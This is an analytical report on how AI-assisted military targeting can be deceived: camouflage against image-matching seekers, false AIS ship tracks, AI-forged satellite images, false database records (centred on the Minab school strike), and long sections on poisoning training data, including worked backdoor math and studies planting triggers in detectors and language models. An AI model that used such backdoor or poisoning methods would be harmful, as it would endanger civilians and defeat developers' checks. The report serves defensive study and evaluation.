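A satellite photograph from August 2023 shows tyres spread over the wings and fuselage of a Russian bomber at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles (480 km) from Ukraine that Ukrainian drones had attacked many times. According to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024), the tyres were meant to confuse missiles, not to act as padding as some observers thought. Some of Ukraine's missiles carry an infrared camera and, during the last part of the flight, compare its view with stored images of targets. Tyres change the aircraft's outline, which could prevent a match.

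In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the US command for the Middle East, said that with tyres on the wings "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". Moore gave no test results or example of a missile that missed. The War Zone treats the statement as confirmation of Russia's motive, but Moore was describing the effect on models. Russia has never explained the tyres, as SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* points out. Photographs confirm that the tyres were used, but their effect on software is an official's claim and the motive is inferred.

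People could still recognise the bombers in the photographs, so exposing the trick took no special analysis. Moore was more worried about how long it would take to adapt the software. Retraining a model might take six months, while the other side can put something else on the wings the next day.

Russia has also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac at Engels-2, beside real bombers, and the outline of a submarine at a naval base. The War Zone infers that they are meant to attract missiles. It adds that Ukraine has used physical decoys more than Russia has, but gives no count of the weapons they drew, so it is unclear how well they work. Decoys may be getting harder to make. General David Allvin, then head of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough, because an opponent's algorithms would also look for the activity and signals of a real aircraft.

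### Stripes against AI-guided drones

In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian army trucks covered, wheels included, in white stripes or swirls. At the time, Ukrainian drones were attacking vehicles up to 200 km behind the front on roads that civilians also use, according to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. One model, the American-made Hornet, reportedly completes the attack itself after an operator chooses a target, which AI may have flagged.

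Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) quotes a Russian military blogger's caption describing the paint as "an attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones". The caption isn't an official statement, but independent experts reached the same conclusion, so the paint's purpose is a well-supported inference. The use of the paint is confirmed. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, considers its effectiveness an open question.

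The stripes could work even if nobody computed the pattern to fool a model. Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, told RFE/RL that they make a truck look unlike the images the detector was trained on. Newdick notes that infrared cameras may be less affected, and a person can spot a striped truck more easily than a green one. Humphreys expects each paint scheme to work only briefly, but retraining the detector would take thousands of images of painted trucks, and Russia could then change the pattern. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology programme, said that Ukraine was adapting continuously but wouldn't say how.

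Some ways of adapting would increase the danger to civilians. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy warned RFE/RL that if a detector trained on military buses is made to accept a wider range of appearances, it could start to flag school buses. Drones could also be taught to look for the stripes. Newdick suggests that this could work because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so a striped vehicle would be "confirmed hostile by default". But a deceiver could then turn a civilian truck into a false target by painting stripes on it, without knowing anything about the model.

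### Ships that weren't there

Large ships broadcast their identity, position and course through the automatic identification system (AIS), a radio system for avoiding collisions. Shore stations and satellites collect the broadcasts, and companies combine them into maps of the world's shipping. In February 2021 AIS data showed nine Swedish warships apparently on manoeuvres. The Swedish navy confirmed that the positions were false.

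Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* describes how an analyst searched the global AIS database for a technical pattern that the false messages shared. The search flagged tracks of nearly 100 warships, mostly American and European, from August 2020 to July 2021. For 15 of the ships, the analyst had satellite images taken at the time of the flagged positions, and none showed a ship there. Images taken when the same ships were broadcasting normally did show a ship at the broadcast position.

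On 17 September 2020, a false track placed the British aircraft carrier *Queen Elizabeth* and five other warships about 20 miles off Ireland. A satellite photograph from that day shows none of them, but the public analysis came about ten months later. Another fake was disproved much faster. On 18 and 19 June 2021, AIS data showed the British destroyer *Defender* and a Dutch frigate sailing from Odesa to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, but witnesses saw both ships in port and a live webcam showed them there. On 23 June the *Defender* did sail past Crimea, and Russia said that its forces had fired warning shots. The webcam couldn't have disproved a false track that day, because the ship was no longer in port.

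The false positions of the 15 ships are confirmed, and those of the other ships are inferred from the pattern in their messages. Nobody has established who was responsible, though Engadget reported that analysts thought it might be Russia. It is also unclear how the false data entered the system. Only shore stations reported it, never satellites, and one position came from a station more than 300 miles away, far beyond normal range. In an earlier case, someone sent the positions of yachts in simulated races to a public tracking site, which passed them on to other services. False data added this way can appear on a commander's map even if no ship near the supposed position has received a false signal.

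Satellite-navigation spoofing can produce a similar track without the crew intending to deceive anyone. A transmitter imitates the satellites' signals, so the ship's receiver calculates a wrong position, which the ship then broadcasts. Spoofing is difficult to prove. Global Fishing Watch's *AIS ship tracking data shows false vessel tracks circling above Point Reyes* describes ships whose reported positions suddenly jumped to the Californian coast, for less than an hour in one case and about two weeks in others. Some of the ships were actually in the eastern Mediterranean or the Sea of Azov, where GPS disruption had been reported. The positions are confirmed to be wrong, but the cause is unknown and spoofing is at most an inference. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, expects the same difficulty with military AI, because interference becomes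 harder to tell from malfunction as systems grow more complex.

### Invented satellite images

During the 2026 war with Iran, the *Tehran Times*, a state-aligned newspaper, posted "before" and "after" satellite images of what it called a destroyed American radar in Qatar. Researchers found that someone had used AI to alter a 2025 Google Earth image of a US base in Bahrain. *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (Chopra, 2026) reported this on 9 March, so the exposure took at most a few weeks. In April, another image appeared to show a US base in Kuwait on fire. Full Fact's *Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online* reports that the image matched no genuine satellite image of an American base there and contained SynthID, a hidden watermark that Google's AI tools add.

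Both forgeries are confirmed, but the methods that exposed them have limits. A watermark helps only if the forger used a tool that adds one. Comparing images requires a recent genuine one, and Planet Labs, a large commercial satellite operator, had stopped releasing high-resolution images of the Middle East for two weeks, according to a Hvylya report citing *The Economist*. Viral pictures supposedly showing that Iran had painted decoy aircraft on the ground are even weaker evidence. Fact Crescendo's *Iran Did Not Confirm Painted Aircraft Decoys in Viral “Satellite” Images* found no Iranian confirmation that it had.

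These pictures circulated among the public, and there is no public evidence that a targeting system processed any of them. If a system that collects social media posts accepted the Qatar image as real, it could record a working radar as destroyed and so miss a real target.

### No public case of a protected site

There appears to be no public case in which a deceiver made a protected site look like a military target to an AI system. The V-weapon deception steered fire towards some civilians and away from others, but it fooled people, and the Germans were already aiming at a city. The Serbian troops in civilian vehicles did the opposite by making soldiers look protected. A false track could have provoked an attack on the *Defender*, but that was a warship. The suspected cause of the Minab school strike is outdated maps rather than deception.

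The absence of a public case is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because armed forces rarely publish the sensor data behind a strike. In Kosovo, even 200 people with access to classified images couldn't confirm about half of the pilots' claims. A pattern that made an AI system mislabel a building would be even harder to find afterwards, because the strike would probably destroy the pattern.

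## Judging the threat from poisoned training data

Most of the effort in poisoning training data comes before the model enters service, and experiments disagree about how much poisoned data an attack needs. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research institute TNO poisoned 20 to 40 per cent of the images for a detector of military vehicles and got mediocre results. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models with 250 documents among millions. Part of the apparent disagreement arises because the first figure is a share of the data and the second is a number of examples.

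### How poisoned examples change a model

Training fits a model to all its examples together, so false examples affect how it treats the rest. A hypothetical model, for instance, separates lorries from missile launchers by length alone. It is trained on 100 pictures of each. The lorries average 8 metres and the launchers 12, and the model sets its boundary halfway between, at 10 metres, and classifies anything longer as a launcher.

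Now a deceiver changes the label on 20 lorries of average length to "launcher". The average for launchers falls to (100 × 12 + 20 × 8) ÷ 120 = 11.3 metres and the boundary to 9.7, so a harmless lorry 9.8 metres long is classified as a launcher. The deceiver has falsified 10 per cent of the labels to move the boundary by 33 centimetres, and anyone who opens those 20 pictures will see that the labels are wrong.

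Correctly labelled pictures can have the same effect. In a clean-label attack, the deceiver makes faint changes to 20 pictures of launchers so that the model measures them as 8 metres long. People still see launchers and approve the label. The average length for launchers falls to 11.2 metres and the boundary to 9.6. A real network relies on thousands of learned features instead of length, which gives the deceiver many more ways to make changes that nobody notices.

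One poisoned example rarely achieves much. *Negative, suppression is VOID* (Strom, 2021), a thesis by a US Marine Corps officer, compared poisoning with adversarial examples on a simple classifier that draws a straight line between two clusters of points. A single poisoned point required a change about 165 times as large as an adversarial example aimed at the same target. It also cut the classifier's accuracy to 77.5 per cent of its former level, which a tester would notice. The lorry model shows why the ratio is so high. To pass off a 9-metre lorry as a launcher, a deceiver can add a metre to its apparent length. To get the same result by adding one training picture, the deceiver must lower the average length of 100 launchers by 2 metres, which would require a picture of a vehicle minus 190 metres long.

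A backdoor avoids this problem because it leaves the boundary alone. Suppose the model also registers whether a white square is visible, and calculates a score:

score = length − 10 + v × square

A positive score means "launcher", and "square" is 1 if the picture contains the square and 0 if not. Ordinary pictures don't contain it, so training on them leaves v at its starting value of 0. The attacker adds ten pictures of 12-metre launchers with a square, all labelled "lorry". The model can fit them by setting v to −4. A 12-metre launcher then scores −2 with a square and is classified as a lorry, but still scores +2 without one. If the attacker instead adds pictures of 8-metre lorries with a square, labelled "launcher", v becomes +4 and the model classifies such lorries as launchers. In a test without squares, v is always multiplied by zero, so the model's accuracy is the same as before the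 poisoning.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, write the training objective for a backdoored detector as a sum of two parts:

minimise over θ:  Σ_clean L(f_θ(x), y) + Σ_poisoned L(f_θ(T(x)), η(y))

Here θ is the set of model parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and f_θ(x) is the model's output on image x. T(x) is the image with the trigger added, and η(y) is the label the deceiver wants instead of the true label y. The developer runs the usual training, which minimises both parts, without knowing that the second exists.

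If a share ρ of the examples is poisoned, the average loss is (1 − ρ) × clean loss + ρ × poisoned loss. Suppose ρ is 1 per cent, the clean loss is 0.1, and the poisoned loss is 4 as long as the model ignores the trigger. The average is then 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 4 = 0.139. If the model learns the trigger and the poisoned loss also falls to 0.1, the average drops to 0.1. Learning the trigger therefore cuts the average loss by 28 per cent without raising the loss on clean examples, even though only 1 per cent of the data is poisoned. Wrong labels without a trigger don't allow this reduction, because similar pictures then have contradictory labels and the model must get some of them wrong.

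The trigger can be an everyday object. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), a face-recognition system misidentified anyone wearing a particular pair of reading glasses as a person the attacker had chosen. The attackers needed no knowledge of the model or the rest of its training data. The survey *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022) describes the same method, with changed labels, used against a model that classifies land use in overhead images. *BadDet* (2022) demonstrated four types of backdoor in object detectors, including one in which a trigger near a person makes the detector miss that person.

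To draw fire onto a protected site this way, the deceiver must also place the trigger on or near it. Hiding one's own vehicles is simpler. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) points out that the trigger could be a marking vehicles carry only in wartime, so no peacetime test would include it.

### Which supply routes a developer can close

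Attacks through **outside labellers** are the easiest to prevent. Hershkovitz estimates that 3 to 5 per cent of labellers working together could significantly alter a model, though this estimate is based partly on evidence about careless online workers and not on tests of military detectors. A developer can employ vetted staff and have three people label each image. If 5 per cent of them are hostile and a computer assigns the images at random, hostile labellers form a majority on only 0.7 per cent of images (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³). Random assignment is essential because hostile labellers could otherwise all choose the same images. These measures do not stop an insider who can edit the finished dataset.

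**Open datasets** are harder to do without. Liezenga and colleagues report that military developers are adopting them, along with ready-made models, because working without them is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. Strom imagines an opponent who posts altered but correctly labelled pictures of military vehicles online and waits for a developer to collect them. Keeping a fixed copy of a dataset prevents later tampering, but it also preserves any poison already there. Hershkovitz notes that copies of Wikipedia can do this by keeping a false edit after editors have removed it from the site.

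One person can inspect a small collection by hand. At ten seconds an image, TNO's 1,456 images would take about four hours. But the inspector would catch only wrong labels and visible patches, not a good clean-label attack.

With **pretrained models**, the deceiver may control the whole training process, not just some of the data. Developers commonly download a finished detector and fine-tune it (train it further) on a smaller set of their own images. In *BadDet+* (2026), Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues fine-tuned compromised traffic-sign detectors on 50 or 100 clean images to see whether this removed the backdoor. In most cases, the trigger still hid more than 40 per cent of the signs that carried it. A larger clean set might work better. The US standards agency NIST built 128 object-detection models, half of them with a backdoor, so that researchers could practise telling them apart (NIST's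 *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*), but no tool can yet guarantee that a model is clean. Developers can keep a deceiver from controlling the training only by training from scratch or by using a supplier whose whole process they can examine, and both are expensive.

A military cannot prevent an opponent from poisoning **data collected during operations**, because the opponent decides what the cameras see. If Ukraine retrains a detector on pictures of Russia's striped trucks, the detector learns from patterns that Russia chose. Liezenga and colleagues likewise expect an opponent to put patches on vehicles or buildings that the other side is likely to film. The military retraining the detector still controls the labels, so the opponent can only add poisoned images that are correctly labelled. It loses that control if it uses the old model to label the new images, because any trick that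 fools the old model then produces wrong labels for training the new one.

### What TNO found when it poisoned a military detector

Because there was no public collection of military images, Liezenga and colleagues built their own, MilCivVeh, from online sources. It has 1,456 images with 2,438 marked objects in three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank. Most of the pictures were taken from ground level, and the vehicles fill more of the frame than they would in drone footage.

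The researchers used an attack from *BadDet* that is meant to change the label of every object in an image when a patch appears anywhere in it. They replaced the original chequerboard patch with a colourful, slightly transparent one and placed it in the top-left corner of images 320 pixels wide. They tried nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels across, and changed the labels in each poisoned training image to "military truck". Then they fine-tuned two public detectors, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, and measured how often the patch produced that label in test images. The ranges below cover the nine patch sizes. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or mislabels them.

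| Detector | Share of training images poisoned | Attack success | F1 on clean test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17–29% | 77–86 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35–52% | 62–75 |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 95 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5–10% | 88–92 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17–39% | 80–86 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37–50% | 65–77 |

The attack performed badly as a backdoor. When it succeeded often, accuracy on ordinary images collapsed, which any developer with a correctly labelled test set would have noticed. In many cases, the detectors mislabelled clean images as military trucks just as frequently as images with the patch. The researchers therefore suspect that the wrong labels caused most of the errors and that the patch had little effect. They also found no pattern linking patch size to success, so an attacker would need trial and error on a model that attackers can't normally access.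 The researchers doubt that the attack is practical in its current form.

Three features of the experiment limit what a commander can conclude from it. First, the wanted label was "military truck", and the single success rate combines errors with different consequences. Some successes may be civilian cars labelled as military, which is the error that endangers protected sites, while others may be tanks labelled as trucks, which would remain targets. Second, the patch sat in a corner, away from the vehicles, although a real deceiver would probably put it on the vehicle. Third, the dataset was so small that 20 per cent of it is fewer than 300 images, which a single dishonest contributor could supply. The original attack, with 30 per cent of images poisoned, had succeeded in 49 per cent of cases on MS COCO and 76 per cent on VOC2007, two public collections of everyday photographs. Both are far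 larger than MilCivVeh, but the higher rate came from the smaller of the two, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

### How well AutoDetect finds poisoned images

The same team built a tool, AutoDetect, that looks for patches in a dataset before training. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs rebuilds ordinary scenes well but strange patterns badly. AutoDetect measures the rebuilding error in every 25-by-25-pixel square of an image and flags the image if the largest error is unusually high compared with the errors in a set of known clean images.

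The table compares methods by the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | MS COCO | MilCivVeh | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.970 |
| TRACE | 0.924 | not tested | 0.939 |
| PAD | 0.633 | 0.902 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM | 0.637 | 0.538 | 0.555 |

PaDiM comes from factory inspection, where all the pictures look alike, and three other methods from that field did no better than guessing on MS COCO. PAD was designed to locate and remove patches, and it ran so slowly that the team tested it only on samples of the two larger collections. The figures for TRACE come from its own developers, and the method requires the trained model, whereas AutoDetect requires only the images.

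On VOC2007, AutoDetect correctly classified 95 per cent of images as poisoned or clean, in a test set where half were poisoned. Poisoned images would be rarer in real training data. If 100 images in 10,000 were poisoned and the tool were right 95 per cent of the time for both types of image, it would flag 95 poisoned images and 495 clean ones. It would still save a lot of work, because checking those 590 by hand would take under two hours, compared with 28 for the whole set.

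With its standard settings, AutoDetect scored 0.503 on patches 10 pixels wide, no better than guessing. In the researchers' own attack test at 30 per cent poisoning, a 10-pixel patch produced the highest attack success rate against YOLOv10, 39 per cent, though they question whether patches this small can poison a model at all. They tested only patches added by computer, and didn't check whether a detector trained on the remaining images would be free of the backdoor. AutoDetect isn't designed to find clean-label changes spread across a whole image.

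### Why 250 documents were enough for language models

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch to test whether an attacker must poison a certain percentage of a model's training data. Developers had assumed so, and found this reassuring because even 0.1 per cent of a large model's training text would be an enormous amount to plant. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred tokens (words or parts of words) of gibberish. These documents were meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appears and then produce nonsense.

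The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning when they trained a model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean ones increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

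For a military user, the small number of poisoned documents needed is more worrying than the gibberish they caused. Anyone would notice gibberish in an intelligence summary, and nobody has shown that 250 documents could make a model misjudge one particular building. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that made the model switch languages. The team didn't test whether backdoors planted this early survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

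### When clean data strengthens the poison

Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data made little difference, but in other experiments it weakened the poison. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where it strengthened the poison. They told a language model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A copy of the original model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German to 72 per cent of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

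An experiment with images is closer to targeting. The team trained a small network on handwritten digits and poisoned 500 examples of the digits 0 to 4 by adding a white patch and the label "7". They then put the patch on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, which they had never poisoned. The network classified 9.8 per cent of these as a 7. After the team added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled examples of 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent, while almost no digits without the patch were classified as a 7. If detectors behave the same way, a trigger planted in pictures of lorries might also work on ambulances, even though the deceiver never altered any pictures of ambulances.

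Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so training can't tell which of them goes with the odd behaviour, and mostly attributes it to the task. Clean examples show the task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. The strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

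where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples and q is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants a and c set how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples and q = 1, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 0.03 however much of it there is.

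The experiments used two small language models and one very small image network, so they don't show that the effect occurs in a full-size detector. But they undermine a common check, in which a developer trains a trial model only on the batch received from a contractor. The developer may find nothing wrong and then mix the batch with exactly the kind of clean data that activates the backdoor, so the trial model should be trained on the mixture instead.

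### Why detectors may be harder to poison than language models

A trigger in an image changes with distance, angle and light, whereas a trigger phrase in text is always the same string of characters. Liu and colleagues trained a detector with a trigger in the top-left corner, then tried the trigger at 144 positions across the image. On average it worked about 4 per cent of the time. To fix this, they trained with pictures of a real mug taken from several angles and pasted in at many sizes and places. This makes the backdoor far more robust but requires more varied poisoned images.

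The amount of information in each example may matter too. The gibberish in 250 documents gives a language model roughly 160,000 tokens to learn from, while 300 images from MilCivVeh contain about 500 labelled objects. This could explain part of the gap between the two results, but nobody has tested it.

Detectors also output many boxes per image, so a backdoor can add a false label without removing the true one. Dunnett and colleagues put triggers on objects in MS COCO images and poisoned only the training data. Three detectors output the attacker's chosen label in 99 per cent of cases, but still output the true label in 45 to 76 per cent. Making objects disappear was less reliable, with one published method succeeding in 29, 44 or 98 per cent of cases, depending on the detector. The detector with the highest rate also lost about a sixth of its ordinary accuracy. When the attackers also controlled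 the training process, objects disappeared in at least 97 per cent of cases on all three detectors.

Dunnett and colleagues conclude that poisoned data alone is an unreliable way to attack detectors, because they count an attack as failed if the detector still gives the true label. That standard is right for hiding a launcher, but it is too lenient towards the detector when the aim is to make a protected site look like a target, since a box labelled both "ambulance" and "launcher" could still start a target nomination. Hiding an object is usually easier than creating a false target with adversarial patches, but the reverse may be true with poisoned data.

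So TNO's high percentages shouldn't reassure a developer whose dataset is large or whose detector was built from a downloaded model. None of these studies includes the experiment that would settle the matter, which is to train a military detector on a fixed set of a few hundred poisoned images and increasing numbers of clean ones, then compare its errors on vehicles with and without the trigger. Developers can run this experiment on their own data.

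## Judging the threat from false records and reports in decision-support systems

A detector can draw a correct box around a building without identifying who uses the building. A decision-support system usually takes that information from a record, and if the record is wrong, even a perfect detector can't correct it. This happened on 28 February 2026, when US missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, that an American database still listed as a military target. The reported findings describe outdated data, not deception, but a deliberately planted false label could have passed through the same steps.

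### The school and the strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood fewer than 100 yards (about 90 metres) from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, according to Air Force Times. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base in one compound. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore report in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* that by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The New York Times (2026) found that the watchtowers were gone and the site had three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. It is unclear exactly when the school opened. It had a website, and an image from December 2025 shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

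The strike came on the first morning of the war, at around 10:45 local time according to the provincial governor, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Just Security's legal analysis, *When Intelligence Fails*, estimates that between 170 and 264 students were present and describes three missiles. After the first, the principal reportedly moved students into a prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second missile hit that room. Other accounts report two missiles, or at least one.

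Counts of the dead differ too. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, while Iranian officials gave a total of at least 175. Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said 150 students were killed, according to *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026). A Bloomberg investigation counted at least 123 children. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the number of schoolchildren at more than 100, based on the group's own record of victims' names and ages. Amnesty International could not independently corroborate the number killed (*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school*, 2026).

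### How the old label survived

In March, people briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the US military develop targets, had labelled the school building as a military target. They said the DIA sent the data containing this label to US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, where officers used it to create coordinates for the strike. Sources for CNN and Reuters agreed that the data was out of date, although the three news organisations may have shared some sources.

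An analyst had recorded the change in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule.

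The age of the images doesn't fully explain the error. The Decoder cites a report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But Bloomberg found playground markings and a football pitch in a commercial image from 2018. If both reports are right, someone who examined even the old imagery closely could have recognized a school. Reviewers may have kept the label because they had no reason to question it.

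The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said that the target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. The sources said that officials ignored repeated warnings for "expediency" and that analysts couldn't update everything before the attack began. Target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target, is optional under US doctrine, and it is unclear whether anyone used it for Minab.

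Few people were available to do such work. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90 per cent and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the site. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that nothing excuses a command that fails to verify its intelligence, but that targeting had declined as a career over two decades.

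Small rates of change add up on a list that nobody updates. If 0.5 per cent of listed buildings pass into civilian use each year, about 49 entries in 1,000 will be wrong after ten years (1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 4.9 per cent). On the first day of the war, US forces struck at least one target every 86 seconds on average.

Extra reviewers help only if they consult something other than the disputed record. Suppose three reviewers each miss a wrong label half the time. One wrong label in eight gets past all three if they use separate sources and make independent errors, but every wrong label gets past them if they all read only the same database entry. Just Security makes this point about military lawyers, whose review would not have exposed the error if it relied on the DIA's classification. Similarly, in 1999 the CIA used outdated maps and misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters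 of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three people.

### Whether AI contributed

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology probably hadn't caused the error. Sources quoted in Albergotti (2026), *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, say the same more firmly. They say the base would have been a "deliberate" target, chosen in advance from a list built up over decades, whereas the military uses AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would have checked the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they saw an anomaly, they could ask for software to compare old and new satellite images, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

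Bloomberg's September account of the inquiry gives AI a larger role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (micaherfan, 2026) summarises that account, but it is a partisan newsletter whose headline goes further than the findings it reports. Investigators listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes, alongside outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Some people at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

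The two accounts are compatible. People created the label and failed to correct it, so the error did not require a model to mistake a school for a base. But staff who believed the software was checking the records had less reason to check them personally. Just Security suggests that Maven may also have taken in the old label and given it "a false aura of analytical confidence", but no public evidence shows that it did. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, discusses the strike alongside earlier American errors, including a 2015 strike that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan.

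Sources also disagree about the role of Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic that works within Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says that it doesn't create targets directly but helps to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. In Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon*, a source close to Anthropic, who has an interest in the answer, says that Claude did not draw up target lists. Military records may not settle such questions. Airwars reports that a military spokesperson, asked about a man killed in the US strikes on Iraq and Syria in February 2024, said it was impossible to tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning.

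### Denials and an unpublished report

In the first days, the US and Israel denied involvement. On 3 March Al Jazeera (2026) argued that the targeting was probably deliberate, a view that the reported findings of the US inquiry don't support. On 7 March President Trump said the strike "was done by Iran". Two days later he wrongly claimed that Iran also had Tomahawks, the American cruise missiles that experts had identified in video from Minab. When asked why nobody else in the administration blamed Iran, he said, "Because I just don't know enough about it", and promised to accept the inquiry's result. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was investigating and that "we never target civilians".

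The New York Times reported on 11 March that the preliminary inquiry held the United States responsible. Officials seem to have known much earlier. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school site, and Bloomberg's sources said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American.

Lawmakers demanded the investigation's findings on 13 July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. By then investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in mid-October that the report had been nearly finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be published until after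 the 3 November elections at the earliest. It appears not to have been released since.

Satellite images that outsiders have examined confirm that the building was converted into a school. The account of how the false label was passed along comes almost entirely from anonymous officials, whose agencies have an interest in which agency is blamed.

### Altered maps and registries

To make a detector label a bus as a launcher, a deceiver has to find a pattern that raises the launcher score above all the others, but in a database they only have to type "launcher". Every label takes the same effort to type, so creating a false target is no harder than hiding a real one. The difficult parts are getting access to the database and avoiding contradiction by other sources.

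A deceiver with access to the database could mark a clinic as a command post, remove it from the no-strike list, or register an ammunition store as a clinic. Blocking a correction would be harder to notice. The label in the Minab entry had been accurate when the building belonged to the base, so nobody had to falsify it for it to be wrong in 2026. If a deceiver had deleted the analyst's note or stopped it from reaching the database, an investigator looking for a falsified entry would have found only an outdated one.

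Outdated records can also help a deceiver who has no access to them. Troops could use a building until the other side lists it, then leave and let civilians move in. The record would be accurate about the past, and an up-to-date image might show only an ordinary building. Whether this is deception depends on the troops' intent, which can't be determined from the record.

The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare military databases with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. This might have saved the school in Minab, since public sources correctly showed its use. But anyone who can change the public map could also influence the check. A deceiver could delete a real school from the map, which would remove the mismatch that should have stopped a strike. They could also add false schools, creating mismatches that protect real military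 sites and use up reviewers' time. If each mismatch took half an hour to resolve, reviewers would spend 100 hours on 200 false schools.

Adding false schools to public data and removing real ones have very different consequences if the deployer lets public data delay a strike but never justify one. False schools would then cause delay and perhaps let some real targets escape. A missing school would still be dangerous, because reviewers who find no mismatch might take that as confirmation that the site is military.

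### Planted reports and communications patterns

Sending in a report is easier than altering a database, but one report may have little effect. The danger comes from counting copies of a report as separate evidence. Suppose that 1 per cent of the buildings in a district have a military use, and that soldiers are four times as likely to be reported at one of these as at an ordinary building. One report raises the probability of military use from 1 to 4 per cent. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 4⁵ = 1,024 and raise the probability to 91 per cent. But if four of the reports repeat the first, the probability should stay at 4 per cent, or at 1 per cent if a deceiver invented the first.

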